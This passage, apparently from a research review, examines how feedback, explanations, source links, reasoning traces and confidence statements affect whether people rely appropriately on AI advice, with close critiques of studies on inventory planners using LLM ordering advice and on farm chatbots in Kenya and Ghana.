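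Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, argue that the way the experiments were run partly explains the poor results. They re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis and found that participants typically had one session, no practice and no information about whether their answers were right. Only 10 of the papers included conditions with such feedback. Those conditions averaged +0.12, compared with −0.17 for the rest, but both estimates are uncertain. The difference was larger when the AI explained its advice (+0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without). No experiment deliberately varied the feedback, so other differences between the studies may explain the gap.

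If feedback does help, planners and farmers may benefit less than these figures suggest. Berger and colleagues note that delayed or noisy feedback hinders learning, and feedback on stock orders and crops is usually both.

Most of these experiments also measure simple accuracy, which gives every mistake the same weight. Vaccaro and colleagues point out that a person may be worth including even when the AI is more accurate on average, if the person catches rare but very expensive errors. Operator B is one percentage point more accurate than the system, but she stops 15 of its 20 wrong recommendations. Where a wrong recommendation could ruin a crop, stopping those 15 may matter far more than the extra point.

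## How explanations, sources and confidence statements change reliance

Operator B rejected three-quarters of the system's wrong recommendations, while operator A rejected only one in five. A firm would like the information on the screen to make its planners more like B. The usual proposal is to show an explanation with each recommendation, and the argument for it goes roughly like this:

1. When a recommendation is wrong, its explanation usually contains a flaw that a reader could notice.
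2. Users read explanations and understand them well enough to notice such flaws.
3. Therefore users who see explanations will accept right recommendations and reject wrong ones.

An explanation can help a user spot a wrong recommendation even if it doesn't reflect how the model reached it. Suppose the explanation for the order of 180 includes the claim that the last promotion doubled sales, but the planner remembers that it had no effect. She has a reason to doubt the order whether or not the model used that claim. But explanations help in this way only if those for right answers look better than those for wrong ones, and people who make this argument usually leave that condition out.

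### How often the flaw is visible

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, had ChatGPT defend both the right and the wrong answer to each of 12 two-choice factual questions, then checked each explanation for contradictions. They found none in the explanations for right answers, but found them in three of the 12 for wrong answers. In one, ChatGPT wrote that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave Brazil's population as about 213 million of the continent's 430 million, which is about half.

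In this small set, a contradiction in the explanation was a reliable sign of a wrong answer, but the other nine wrong answers had no contradiction. Their explanations must have contained a mistake somewhere, which a reader could find only by already knowing the facts or looking them up. A planner who knows her product would be more likely to spot such mistakes than someone answering trivia questions, at least in claims about the product.

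The second premise also has mixed support. When 308 American adults saw these answers, they agreed with the wrong answer 69.7 per cent of the time if its explanation contradicted itself, and 83.3 per cent if it didn't. So some people noticed the contradictions and acted on them, but most still gave the wrong answer, even though the explanations were under 180 words and needed no specialist knowledge. The comparison covers only three contradictory explanations, which arose by chance, so part of the difference may come from the questions.

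Asking for more explanation did not help much either. In an earlier session, Kim and colleagues watched 16 people answer questions with ChatGPT. The participants ended up agreeing with ChatGPT's first answer in 9 of the 13 tasks where it was wrong. Participants then repeated the tasks with suggested follow-up prompts, such as asking the model why its answer might be wrong. They changed their answer in only 3 of 47 tasks, though their confidence rose in 19 and fell in 8.

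### Explanations and links compared

In the main experiment, 308 participants recruited online each answered eight questions with help from a fictitious AI called Theta, which was wrong half the time. Theta's answers came with an explanation, three links to sources, both or neither. Kim and colleagues chose questions that fewer than half of pilot participants got right, and they did not tell participants in the main experiment whether their answers were correct.

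| What people saw | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers | Final answers that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Links | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| Explanation and links | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

The last column averages people's accuracy on Theta's right and wrong answers. In the first row, people agreed more often with wrong answers than with right ones, because the wrong answers to these questions tended to be more believable. The differences between rows are therefore more informative than the accuracy levels themselves.

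Explanations made people agree more with Theta whether it was right or wrong. Agreement rose by 11 points for right answers and about 5 for wrong ones, but Kim and colleagues report no reliable difference between the two increases. Links raised agreement with right answers by 6 points and lowered agreement with wrong ones by 10, and the difference between these two effects was statistically significant.

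Whether a firm should show links instead of explanations depends partly on how often the system is right. If people agreed with the system at the same rates whatever its accuracy, they would do better with explanations than with links once it was right more than about 75 per cent of the time, because there would be more right answers for them to accept. With a system that was right 90 per cent of the time, people who saw explanations would be right about 72 per cent of the time (0.9 × 78.2 + 0.1 × 17.2), and those who saw links about 69 per cent.

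The costs of the two mistakes can reverse this again. If following wrong advice costs 9,000 and rejecting right advice costs 1,000, as in the earlier example, mistakes on 100 recommendations from the 90 per cent system would cost about 94,000 with explanations and 85,000 with links. People would probably trust a system with such a good record more than they trusted Theta, so these figures only illustrate how much the choice depends on the system's accuracy and the cost of each mistake.

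### Links that people don't open

Participants opened a link in only about a quarter of the cases where they had one, and 189 of the 308 never opened any. Although the sources were genuine, relevant and generally accurate, participants who opened a link when Theta was wrong gave the right answer only 37.0 per cent of the time, compared with 24.2 per cent for those who didn't. Those who opened a link also took about twice as long. Participants chose whether to click, so some of the difference in accuracy may be because more careful people clicked more often.

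Links also raised confidence among people who did not open them. For right answers without an explanation, adding links raised average confidence from 4.55 to 5.50 on a seven-point scale, though people opened a link in only 28 per cent of cases. If the people who opened one had started at the average and all risen to the maximum of 7, they would account for 0.28 × (7 − 4.55) = 0.69 of the 0.95-point rise. The rest would have to come from people who did not open one.

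A link that doesn't support the claim can look the same as one that does until someone opens it, so it would probably reassure people too. Kim and colleagues didn't test this, because all their sources were relevant. But several participants wrote that just having sources made an answer more credible, and 29 said they had rejected answers for lacking them. In the earlier example of the insecticide leaflet, a farmer who saw the link without opening it might feel more confident in a dose ten times too high.

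People say they check answers more often than these click counts suggest. *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,000 American chatbot users. About 95 per cent said they sometimes verified answers, but not always, and only 39 people said they never did. In separate interviews with eight users, one said she probably wouldn't want to check a source when she was in a rush. The interviewees tended to prefer an excerpt from the source, because an excerpt shows which statement the source is supposed to support and takes less effort to check.

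### Reasoning traces and two-sided arguments

The participants in Kim and colleagues' experiment could check some answers by opening links. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) instead tried to give people little except the explanation to judge an answer by. They recruited high-school graduates online and showed them mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from the entrance exam for India's leading engineering colleges. The participants could follow an argument but usually didn't know enough to solve the problem themselves.

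Each person judged eight answers from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, four right and four wrong, and earned a 25-cent bonus for each correct judgement. The researchers divided participants into five groups of 25. The first group saw only the answer, and the second also saw the model's full reasoning trace. The third saw a summary of the trace, similar to what many commercial products show. The fourth saw a one-sided explanation arguing that the answer was right. The fifth saw a two-sided explanation of why the answer might be right and why it might be wrong.

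| What people saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Difference (points) | Correct judgements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 | 53.8% |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 | 60.4% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 | 56.2% |
| One-sided explanation | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 | 58.3% |
| Two-sided arguments | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 | 60.4% |

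The figures differ slightly between the paper's tables. Calculating the shares of wrong answers accepted from the paper's precision and recall gives about 53, 55, 52, 58 and 47 per cent, in the order of the rows above.

In Palod and colleagues' study, people who saw the trace accepted wrong answers as often as people who saw only the answer, but accepted right answers much more often. They distinguished right answers from wrong ones as well as people who saw two-sided arguments did. These results don't support the paper's conclusion that traces, like one-sided explanations, increase acceptance "regardless of their correctness", and that only two-sided arguments help people make this distinction.

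Palod and colleagues also claim in their introduction that traces and one-sided explanations significantly increased false trust compared with the answer alone. They define false trust as the share of accepted answers that were wrong. But this share was highest for the answer alone, at 47.3 per cent, against 43.9 per cent for one-sided explanations and 41.9 per cent for traces. In a footnote, they acknowledge the high figure and suggest that participants knew too little to judge a bare answer.

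The significance tests compare the other conditions only with two-sided arguments, so they don't show how a one-sided explanation or the trace compares with the answer alone. Compared with two-sided arguments, people accepted wrong answers significantly more often with a one-sided explanation (*p* = 0.017) and were significantly less accurate with the answer alone (*p* = 0.032). The trace did not differ significantly from two-sided arguments on either measure. Neither of the two significant results would remain significant after the simplest correction for making four comparisons on each outcome, which would require *p* below 0.0125.

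The table allows a rough version of the missing comparison. The trace raised acceptance of right answers by 14.6 points over the answer alone. The margin of error would be about 13 points if every judgement were independent, but it is wider because each person made several judgements. One-sided explanations raised acceptance of wrong answers by 3.8 points, with a margin of about 14, so the experiment is too small to show whether they mislead people more than a bare answer does. It does provide some evidence that explanations arguing both sides are safer than one-sided ones.

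The two-sided arguments came from another LLM, which wrote reasons for and against every answer without being told which answers were correct, so it had to object to correct answers too. For one correct solution, it warned that the solver might have misapplied a symmetry property or made an error in the integration, but it didn't identify a mistake. If every order came with a warning that the promotion might disappoint, the planner would probably learn to skip it. An objection is more useful if it contains something she can check, such as the sales from the last two promotions.

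### Explanations that feel helpful

Palod and colleagues also asked participants whether each explanation had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. Participants said yes for 83.0 per cent of the one-sided explanations but only 56.5 per cent of the reasoning traces. The one-sided explanations could not have been a record of how DeepSeek-R1 reached its answers, because a different model, DeepSeek-V3, wrote them afterwards. A planner's feeling that she understands the 180 is therefore weak evidence that she does. Palod and colleagues cite a similar finding by Sharma and colleagues, whose participants trusted responses with unfaithful explanations as much as those with genuine ones when they saw only one response at a time.

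When people found a trace helpful, they accepted the answer 86.7 per cent of the time, and 55.8 per cent of their judgements were correct. When they found it unhelpful, they accepted only 35.6 per cent of answers, and 66.7 per cent of their judgements were correct. These figures imply that the answer was wrong in about 56 per cent of cases when people found the trace unhelpful and 45 per cent when they found it helpful. Finding a trace unhelpful was therefore weak evidence that the answer was wrong. People who found a trace helpful treated that as much stronger evidence of a correct answer than it was.

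### Where a confidence figure comes from

If the planner can't judge the explanation, she might prefer an estimate of how likely the recommendation is to be right. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (Yeh, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes several ways to get one from an LLM.

The simplest way to get a confidence statement is to ask the model for a percentage. The model generates "90 per cent" in the same way as the rest of its text, so the figure may not match how often it is right. Palod and colleagues cite research by Xiong and colleagues which found that models are often overconfident when asked for their confidence, particularly on tasks that need specialist knowledge.

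Software can also use the probabilities that the model assigned to its own tokens. If the answer has *n* tokens with probabilities *p*₁ to *pₙ*, a common score is their geometric mean,

(*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *pₙ*)^(1/*n*).

The *n*th root stops long answers from scoring lower because they have more tokens, but it can hide a low probability on the token that matters most. Suppose the model writes "I recommend ordering 180 units", and the five tokens have probabilities of 0.95, 0.9, 0.95, 0.5 and 0.99. The score is 0.83, even though the probability of "180" is only 0.5. A firm that cares about the order quantity should check that token's probability separately. Even then, 0.5 is the probability that the model writes "180", which may differ from the probability that 180 is a good order.

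The third method scores a recommendation by the share of the repeated runs described earlier that agree, so 52 runs out of 100 would give 0.52. For answers in words, the software first has to group those that mean the same thing. For orders, somebody has to decide whether 178 and 180 count as the same answer. A low score is a useful warning that the recommendation is unstable, but a high score is less reassuring, because a model that makes the same mistake in every run, such as counting the promotion twice, will still get a perfect score.

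A firm can correct any of these scores if it has records of which past answers were right. Yeh and colleagues use Platt scaling, which converts a raw score *s* into a corrected one:

*s*′ = σ(*w* × logit(*s*) + *b*).

The logit of *s* is the natural logarithm of *s*/(1 − *s*), and σ turns the result back into a number between 0 and 1. The firm chooses *w* and *b* so that the corrected scores fit its records as closely as possible. With *w* = 0.4 and *b* = 0, a raw score of 0.9 becomes 0.71 and one of 0.99 becomes 0.86, which would suit a badly overconfident model. The corrected scores match how often the recommendations are right more closely. But as long as *w* is positive, the recommendations stay in the same order of confidence, so the scores are no better at separating right recommendations from wrong ones.

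A program in the pipeline then looks up phrases that readers associate with the corrected confidence score, and an LLM rewrites the answer to include them. This improved calibration by up to 58 per cent on three sets of test questions. However, LLMs also judged how confident each phrase sounds, so the phrases may affect human readers differently.

### How people read confidence

Even an accurate confidence figure can mislead readers who interpret it differently from the people who calculated it. Warren and colleagues showed their eight interviewees chatbot answers with labels such as "high confidence" or "85%". Some took a percentage to be the probability that the answer was right. Others thought it was the share of the answer that was accurate, or the share that came from the cited source. One participant took high confidence to mean that the system had already checked the answer, so she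 would not need to. Several people switched between interpretations during their interview.

A planner who sees "85%" next to an order for 180 units could wonder whether it refers to the quantity, the demand forecast or the chance of running out. A firm can avoid some of this confusion by stating what the number measures, for example "orders with this score were within 10 units of the best order 85 per cent of the time".

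In the third part of the study, 5,151 American adults each saw one example chatbot conversation about gardening, mathematics or medicine. The answer was either right or wrong, and most versions included a confidence statement or sources. These indicators had small effects on how accurate and trustworthy people thought the chatbot was, and the effects disappeared once people learned whether the answer was right. People were sceptical of the medical answers whichever indicator they saw. The experiment measured opinions of an example rather than decisions, so it shows only indirectly how indicators affect reliance. The planner may have to wait weeks to learn how an order turned out, so a misleading indicator could influence her for longer than it did these participants.

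Words that express confidence have similar problems, and their meaning also depends on the language. For *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) prompted models to express certainty or doubt while answering about 7,500 multiple-choice questions in English, French, German, Japanese and Mandarin. Expressions of certainty are not directly comparable across languages, so annotators in each language rated how certain GPT-4o's answers sounded. Of the answers expressing near-absolute certainty, 15 per cent were wrong, from 11 per cent in English to 18 per cent in Mandarin.

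GPT-4o's answers were wrong less often when they sounded certain than they were overall. Its overall error rate was about 19 per cent in English and 24 per cent in Mandarin. But it sounded certain in 80 per cent of its Mandarin answers, compared with 42 per cent of its English ones. For two smaller Llama models, answers that sounded certain were about as likely to be wrong as answers that sounded doubtful. All three models date from 2024, so the error rates probably don't apply to current ones.

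Rathi and colleagues showed bilingual speakers the opening of an AI's answer to a hard geography question, such as "I think it's", without the answer itself. Participants chose whether to rely on the AI or look the answer up. They were more likely to rely on an opening that expressed doubt in Japanese than on its English translation. GPT-4o expressed doubt most often in Japanese, but readers were also more inclined to ignore it in that language, which could reduce any protection it gave them. A company that translates its chatbot for farmers in another country would therefore need to retest its expressions of doubt there.

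Models rarely express doubt unless prompted, and Rathi and colleagues cite earlier work in which people relied on plain answers even more than on answers that sounded certain. This fits with a 2025 study by Steyvers and colleagues which, as Palod and colleagues summarise it, found that users overestimated an LLM's accuracy when they read its default explanations.

Palod and colleagues describe an experiment by Zhang and colleagues, on an earlier kind of AI, in which showing people the system's confidence made their trust better calibrated. Their decisions did not become more accurate, because they couldn't tell right answers from wrong ones when the system was equally confident in both.

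### Making people more cautious

Some interventions aim to make users less willing to accept advice. According to Palod and colleagues, Bo and colleagues (2025) tested several on people using LLM advice and found that the interventions reduced over-reliance but did not improve appropriate reliance. Warren and colleagues describe another study in which highlighting uncertain parts of an answer reduced over-reliance but also made people reject more correct answers.

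Operator A, who accepted 80 per cent of the recommendations at random, shows how this can happen. Suppose a warning on the screen makes her accept only 60 per cent, still at random. She now accepts 12 wrong recommendations instead of 16, and the software company can truthfully advertise a 25 per cent reduction in over-reliance. But she also accepts 48 right ones instead of 64, so the number she handles correctly falls from 68 to 56.

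The warning might still be worth having, because with the unequal costs of 9,000 and 1,000 it would reduce her total cost from 160,000 to 140,000. However, rejecting every recommendation would cost only 80,000, so the warning would be a poor substitute for helping her recognise the wrong ones.

### Explanations that cite evidence

The most encouraging results come from people who knew their subject, the 23 experienced trivia players whom Gor and colleagues studied in the tournament described earlier. In part of each game, a team agreed on its own answer, saw answers from two AI teammates with confidence scores and explanations, and then gave a final answer. The teams were right 42.8 per cent of the time before seeing the AI answers and 81.7 per cent afterwards. Choosing one of the two AI answers at random would have given a correct answer 59.4 per cent of the time, and always choosing the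 better one would have done so 77.6 per cent of the time.

Explanations that cited specific clues in the question helped teams abandon wrong answers 12 per cent more often. In one case, one AI gave the same answer as the players' own guess, with a confidence score of 95 per cent, while another gave a different answer with a score of 80 per cent. The players switched to the second answer, which was correct, because its explanation cited the text of the question. The citation was useful because they could check it against the question immediately.

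Gor and colleagues caution that their data are observational. The AI may have given better explanations on questions that were easier to get right, so the citations may not account for all of the 12 per cent. An experienced player who reviewed recordings of the games judged explanations to be the deciding factor in only 4.4 per cent of decisions. More often, teams relied on their own knowledge or followed the AIs when the AIs agreed with each other. Teams used confidence scores in only 2.2 per cent of decisions, and just 52.3 per cent of those decisions were right. The scores came from differently built systems, so an answer scored at 95 per cent by one AI was not necessarily more likely to be right than an answer scored at 80 per cent by another.

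Agreement between AIs was usually a good guide, but it could reinforce mistakes. When one of the AIs repeated a team's own wrong answer, the team did not adopt the correct answer from the other AI 64.5 per cent of the time. The planner would face the same risk if she typed in a guess of 180 and two models confirmed it.

The players also tended to choose explanations with superficial features, such as quotations or many words shared with the question, although coherent reasoning was a better guide to whether the answer was right. Evidence from the question was among the best predictors of both the players' choices and the correctness of the answer. Adding quotations could therefore make an AI more persuasive without making it more accurate, so readers still need to check that a quotation supports the answer.

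With practice, teams got better at choosing between AIs that disagreed. The share of these cases in which they picked the right one rose from 27.1 to 75.0 per cent over the tournament. The players had advantages that operators often lack, including teammates to argue with and the correct answer within minutes. But they were skilled people working under time pressure on familiar material, so they resemble planners more than the participants in the other experiments do.

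For the order of 180, an explanation of this kind would quote the sentence in the supplier's email that gives the new delivery date. It would also give the extra sales from each of the last two promotions and name the file they came from. The planner could check the date against the email and look up the sales figures before placing the order. If the model had mistaken a delay to an earlier shipment for a delay to this one, she might notice the error when she read the quoted sentence.

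## Whether planners, farmers and other operators rely on the advice appropriately

Experienced trivia players can learn within one tournament which AI to follow. Planners and farmers get slower feedback and have more to lose, so results from quizzes may not carry over to them. Some studies of planners, farmers and similar operators measure how much they say they trust a system, and others measure how often they accept its advice. Very few measure acceptance of right and wrong advice separately, and only that measure distinguishes operator B from operator A.

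### How good the ordering advice was

The study closest to the planner's situation, by Baek and colleagues, compared an ordering rule, LLMs and people. Before involving any people, they measured the quality of the advice on 1,320 cases, 720 with artificial demand and 600 based on sales of fashion products at the retailer H&M. Deliveries arrived immediately in a third of the cases and took four periods in another third. In the rest, each order was equally likely to take one, two or three periods or never to arrive.

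The score is the profit as a share of what a seller would earn by meeting all demand with nothing left over. A loss scores zero. With the planner's figures, a perfect week earns 100 × 4 = 400. If she sold 90 units every week and always had 30 left, she would earn 360 − 30 = 330 a week and score 330 / 400 = 0.825.

The rule scored 0.445 on average. An LLM (Gemini 3 Flash) scored 0.494 when it set every order itself and 0.538 when it adjusted the rule's order. When the LLM only forecast demand and the rule computed the order, the score was 0.501.

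More than four-fifths of the improvement from 0.445 to 0.538 came from the cases with unpredictable deliveries. In those cases, the rule scored 0.154 and the LLM adjusting the rule scored 0.385. The rule did poorly because it treats a lost order as still on its way. In the other cases, the rule scored about 0.59 and the LLM about 0.61. A firm whose software already writes off lost shipments should therefore benefit less from the LLM's adjustments.

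The benefit also depended on the model. The rule averaged 0.21 on the H&M products with unpredictable deliveries. Gemini 3 Flash raised this to 0.34 by adjusting the rule's orders, but GPT-5 Mini lowered it to 0.18.

Baek and colleagues also found that the LLM responded weakly to costs, as Liu and colleagues had found with the newsvendor problem. When the critical fractile rose from 0.50 to 0.95, the share of periods with stock left over rose from 47 to 60 per cent for the rule, but only from 74 to 76 per cent for the LLM acting alone and from 67 to 74 per cent for the LLM adjusting the rule. A planner using this model should therefore be most suspicious of large orders for products with low margins.

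### What people added

In the second part of the study, 69 people played an ordering game in a classroom. Each was asked to manage three H&M products (a swimwear item, a blazer and a pair of trousers), with a different kind of help for each. The researchers assigned the kinds of help at random and had registered their hypotheses beforehand. Some participants didn't finish, leaving 187 completed games.

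With the first kind of help, participants saw the rule's recommendation and then chose the order. With the second, they also saw the LLM's recommendation and its written reasons. With the third, the LLM placed the orders and participants could send it written guidance every four periods.

| Who set the order | Average score |
|---|---|
| Rule, no person | 0.376 |
| LLM adjusting the rule, with occasional human guidance | 0.464 |
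| Person, after seeing the rule's advice | 0.466 |
| LLM adjusting the rule, no person | 0.482 |
| Person, after seeing the rule's advice and the LLM's advice and reasons | 0.534 |

People who saw the LLM's advice scored about 11 per cent more than the LLM alone, and about 15 per cent more than people who saw only the rule's advice. Both differences were statistically significant. This is better than the usual result in the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled.

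If the participants had copied the LLM, they would have scored about 0.482. They must therefore have changed some of its orders, and the changes helped more than they hurt. That is encouraging, but it doesn't prove that they could tell good recommendations from bad ones. Someone who always ordered halfway between the rule's recommendation and the LLM's could beat both without knowing which was closer. For example, if the best order was 155, the rule's 134 would be 21 units too low and the LLM's 180 would be 25 too high, but the midpoint, 157, would be only 2 too high.

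People also raised the LLM's score by less than the rule's (0.052 against 0.090). Baek and colleagues suggest that people and LLMs improve on the rule through the same kind of reasoning about context, and can catch each other's errors because they don't always make the same ones. If so, people will have less to correct when a model is better at spotting lost orders.

Occasional guidance did not seem to help the LLM, which scored 0.464 with it and 0.482 without it. One participant told the LLM to "make way more generous orders", so it had to decide how many more units to order and for how long. Baek and colleagues acknowledge that stronger models or more frequent guidance could change this result. For now, the result supports letting the planner make the final decision on each order rather than having her give the LLM only occasional guidance.

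### When people overrode the LLM

Participants departed from the order quantities the LLM recommended, often sensibly. In the trousers game, each order had a one-in-four chance of never arriving. The LLM sometimes failed to detect missing orders and kept following the rule. In the later periods, participants ordered much more than it recommended.

The same thing could happen to the planner. Suppose 100 of the 300 units in her inventory position were in a shipment that the carrier has lost. The rule still recommends ordering 134 units, but she has only 200 on hand or on the way, so she needs to order 234. She can find out about the loss by phoning the carrier, even if she knows nothing about the LLM.

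During the summer, participants ordered fewer blazers than the LLM recommended, and they ordered more than it recommended as autumn approached and demand rose. Participants who had the third kind of help also mentioned the seasons in their written guidance.

Participants often departed furthest from the LLM's orders just after a jump in demand. Baek and colleagues take this as a sign that participants had noticed information the LLM missed. But participants may also have been chasing demand, as the LLM did in the earlier example when demand reached 145. A jump in demand justifies a larger order only if the higher demand continues.

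These patterns are averages over all participants, so they can hide disagreement. If half the participants had ordered 40 units more than the LLM recommended and the other half 40 fewer, the average difference would be zero. Baek and colleagues do not report how often people overrode good recommendations and how often they overrode bad ones.

### How many people gained

Baek and colleagues estimated how many people, when advised by the LLM, beat both their own unaided score and the LLM's score alone. They wanted to rule out the possibility that the average was higher only because weak players copied the LLM and strong players ignored it, in which case nobody would have beaten both scores.

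Nobody played the same product both with and without the LLM's advice, so the researchers could not calculate any individual's gain. They could, however, calculate a minimum for the share of people who gained:

share who gained ≥ the largest value of *F*ₐ(*t*) − *F*ᵦ(*t*).

Here *F*ₐ(*t*) is the share of people whose better alternative would give them a score of *t* or less, and *F*ᵦ(*t*) is the share who score *t* or less with the LLM's advice. Suppose the better alternative would give 80 per cent of people a score of 0.52 or less, but only 40 per cent score that low with the advice. Then 60 per cent score above 0.52 with the advice, while only 20 per cent could have done so with their better alternative, so at least 40 per cent must have gained.

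| Product | Minimum share who gained (95% interval) | Average gain in score (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Swimwear | 60.5% (36.0 to 80.5) | 0.048 (0.004 to 0.091) |
| Blazer | 30.2% (12.0 to 58.0) | −0.012 (−0.037 to 0.009) |
| Trousers | 35.9% (15.6 to 66.0) | 0.022 (−0.034 to 0.074) |

Baek and colleagues conclude that at least 30 to 60 per cent of people gained, depending on the product, and point out that every interval for this share excludes zero. Excluding zero is weaker evidence than it seems, because the formula never gives a negative number. With only about 20 people in each group, it would typically give a minimum of roughly 10 to 20 per cent by chance even if nobody had gained. Of the three figures, only the one for swimwear is far above that.

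The average gain was clearly positive only for swimwear. For the blazer, it was slightly below zero, so if nearly a third of people gained, others must have done worse than their better alternative. The LLM alone did particularly well on the blazer, so some participants may have overridden good advice.

### From the classroom to the warehouse

The participants played a voluntary game that did not affect their grades. They also learned the full demand in every period, even when they ran out of stock. Real planners often don't know how many customers left without buying, and they answer to a manager. The experiment therefore gives little indication of how planners behave after months of using the same system.

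The study by Baek and colleagues also doesn't show what made the LLM's advice useful. Participants who received the advice got both a better recommendation and the reasoning behind it, so either could explain their higher scores. A group that saw only the LLM's number would have separated the two effects. The distinction matters because, in the experiment by Kim and colleagues, explanations made people agree more with wrong answers as well as right ones. Baek and colleagues did not directly measure whether participants' trust matched the LLM's reliability.

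Researchers were studying how people override conventional software at work before they studied reliance on language models. Fildes and colleagues (2009) analysed demand forecasts from four supply-chain companies, where staff could adjust the software's figures. According to Baek and colleagues' summary, small adjustments tended to make the forecasts less accurate and larger ones tended to improve them. One likely reason is that people make large changes when they have specific news, such as a promotion, and small ones when a number just looks wrong to them.

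If the same holds for LLM advice, the planner should be wary of lowering 180 to 175 because 180 feels a little high. She would have a better reason to lower it to 134 after learning that the sales team had cancelled the promotion.

Sun and colleagues (2022) studied packing decisions in a warehouse, where workers sometimes departed from an algorithm's instructions. Baek and colleagues report that the study showed the value of an algorithm that anticipates and allows for such departures. A firm can therefore treat overrides as information about what its software is missing. Neither study involved an LLM, which, unlike this older software, also gives a persuasive reason for each number.

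### Advice that an extension officer has checked

In many countries, farmers get advice from extension officers, agricultural advisers employed by the government. *Pezego-HITL* (Li, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes an app in Ghana that farmers use to report pest damage. An LLM drafts advice, and an extension officer approves or edits it.

The researchers surveyed 36 farmers in the Ashanti region, who mainly grow maize. All but two agreed that knowing an officer had checked the report makes them trust the advice more, and the farmers rated this statement 4.50 on average on a scale from 1 to 5.

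Li and colleagues say this proves that purely automated advice is less credible than advice checked by a person, but the survey can't show that because it had no comparison group of farmers who received unchecked advice. The farmers also gave an average rating of 4.31 to the statement that they trust the app's recommendations, and every other statement averaged above 4. Some of them may have rated the app highly out of politeness, since the researchers had just shown it to them.

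If officers' checks raise trust, the added trust is appropriate only to the extent that the officers catch mistakes. During training sessions, officers reviewed 135 of the LLM's drafts. They accepted 116 without substantial changes and corrected 19, usually by changing or adding details about the pesticide and its dose.

Li and colleagues count a draft as correct if an officer accepted it, so their figures cannot reveal over-reliance. If 11 of the accepted drafts were wrong, the paper would report the same results, and 11 farmers would receive bad advice with an officer's approval. To find such cases, a second expert would have to review the accepted drafts without knowing what the first officer had decided.

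Of the 30 officers surveyed, 14 agreed that they had noticed the LLM making a mistake or giving incorrect advice, which suggests that its mistakes were not rare. The paper describes this as mistakes in nearly half of the cases, but 14 of 30 is the share of officers who had noticed any mistake, so the error rate could be much lower.

Officers also have little time for careful checks, since each supports an average of about 1,500 farmers. Wrong advice that they approve could reach other farmers, because the system stores approved advice and reuses it for similar reports. In a simulation with 1,240 reports, it answered 60 per cent with stored advice. If an officer approved a wrong dose for one maize farmer, others with the same pest at the same stage of growth might receive it as expert-verified advice.

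### What surveys of chatbot users can show

Digital Green's Farmer.Chat has been studied more than most farm chatbots. *Farmer.Chat* (Singh, Wang'ombe and colleagues, 2024) draws on interviews, focus groups, usability tests and surveys with more than 300 users in Kenya. The researchers chose active users, and one round of focus groups was limited to people who asked the chatbot at least two questions a week. Farmers who stopped using it after receiving bad advice were unlikely to take part, so the study probably overstates how much the average farmer trusts the chatbot.

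Extension staff may not always be able to check an LLM's advice. In the same interviews, Kenyan extension agents said farmers frequently asked them about subjects beyond their technical expertise. On those subjects, an agent may be no better than the farmer at recognising a wrong answer.

*Smallholder farmers are following AI recommendations*, a later survey by 60 Decibels with Digital Green, covered what 450 Kenyan farmers who used a chatbot did as well as what they thought. Ninety-nine per cent called the chatbot's recommendations trustworthy.

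The interviewers reminded farmers of the last three questions they had asked the chatbot, without showing them its replies, and asked what they had done. Two-thirds reported taking action in response, and 80 per cent of those described an action that fully or partly matched the recommendation. Roughly half of the farmers therefore seem to have followed at least part of the advice. This is better evidence than answers to a general question about trust, because a farmer who only wanted to please the interviewer would have had to remember what the chatbot had recommended.

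Some of these farmers might have done the same thing without the chatbot. For example, a maize grower who asks about armyworm may already be planning to spray. 60 Decibels also does not report whether the recommendations were right. If 10 per cent were wrong, farmers who followed almost all of them would have followed many wrong recommendations, and the survey would still have counted this as success.

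Women reported greater trust in the chatbot's information than men did, and were more likely to have changed how they manage their farms because of it (72 per cent against 58). They benefit more if the advice is good but are also more exposed to any errors in it, so Digital Green would need to check separately how accurate the answers to women's questions are.

Rural 21's *Testing AI advisory services* reports preliminary findings from tests of the same chatbot in India and Kenya. Farmers trusted advice more when it agreed with their own experience and with advice they already received from other sources. Comparing advice in this way is a sensible check for strange recommendations, but a farmer who relies on it too heavily will reject correct advice that is new to him and accept familiar mistakes. For example, if his father always applied too much fertiliser, a chatbot that recommends the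 same amount will seem reliable.

Other studies measure satisfaction or frequency of use, which are less direct evidence of reliance. The survey by Collis and colleagues mainly measured satisfaction. *Kissan-Dost* (2026) tested a chatbot that turns soil-sensor readings into WhatsApp messages, such as a warning that a cotton field is too dry and needs water by the next evening. Farmers had largely stopped using a dashboard by its second week, but in the following phase they used the chatbot almost every day. Frequent use gives farmers more chances both to notice errors and to act on them.

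### Trials still under way

Randomised trials should provide better evidence on whether farm chatbots help. *Improving smallholder agriculture with generative AI* (Abate, 2025) is a registered trial of Farmer.Chat in 600 Kenyan villages, half of which get help installing the app. It runs until March 2027 and measures farmers' knowledge, use of advice, farming practices, harvests and income. A similar trial, *Leveraging the Transformational Potential of AI to Empower Small-Scale Farmers in Ethiopia*, covers 317 villages until the end of 2027 and also measures farmers' confidence in their decisions. J-PAL's *LLM-Powered Digital Advisory Services for Agripreneurs and Smallholders* describes another study in Kenya, which looks at a WhatsApp chatbot for farmers and the local businesses that serve them.

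Large randomised trials of digital advice to farmers are feasible. Cole, Goldberg and colleagues evaluated one advisory service in *The impact of digital agricultural extension service* (2025) by randomising its introduction among 13,675 rice farmers in India, although their summary does not mention an LLM.

If a trial finds that villages with a chatbot harvest more than villages without one, the advice and farmers' use of it do more good than harm on average. That is very useful to know, but it does not show that farmers reject bad advice. Suppose a chatbot is right 90 per cent of the time, right advice raises profit by 100 and wrong advice lowers it by 300. A farmer who follows all the advice gains 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 300 = 60 per recommendation on average. The trial would show a benefit, even though following the wrong advice had reduced the average gain from 90 to 60.

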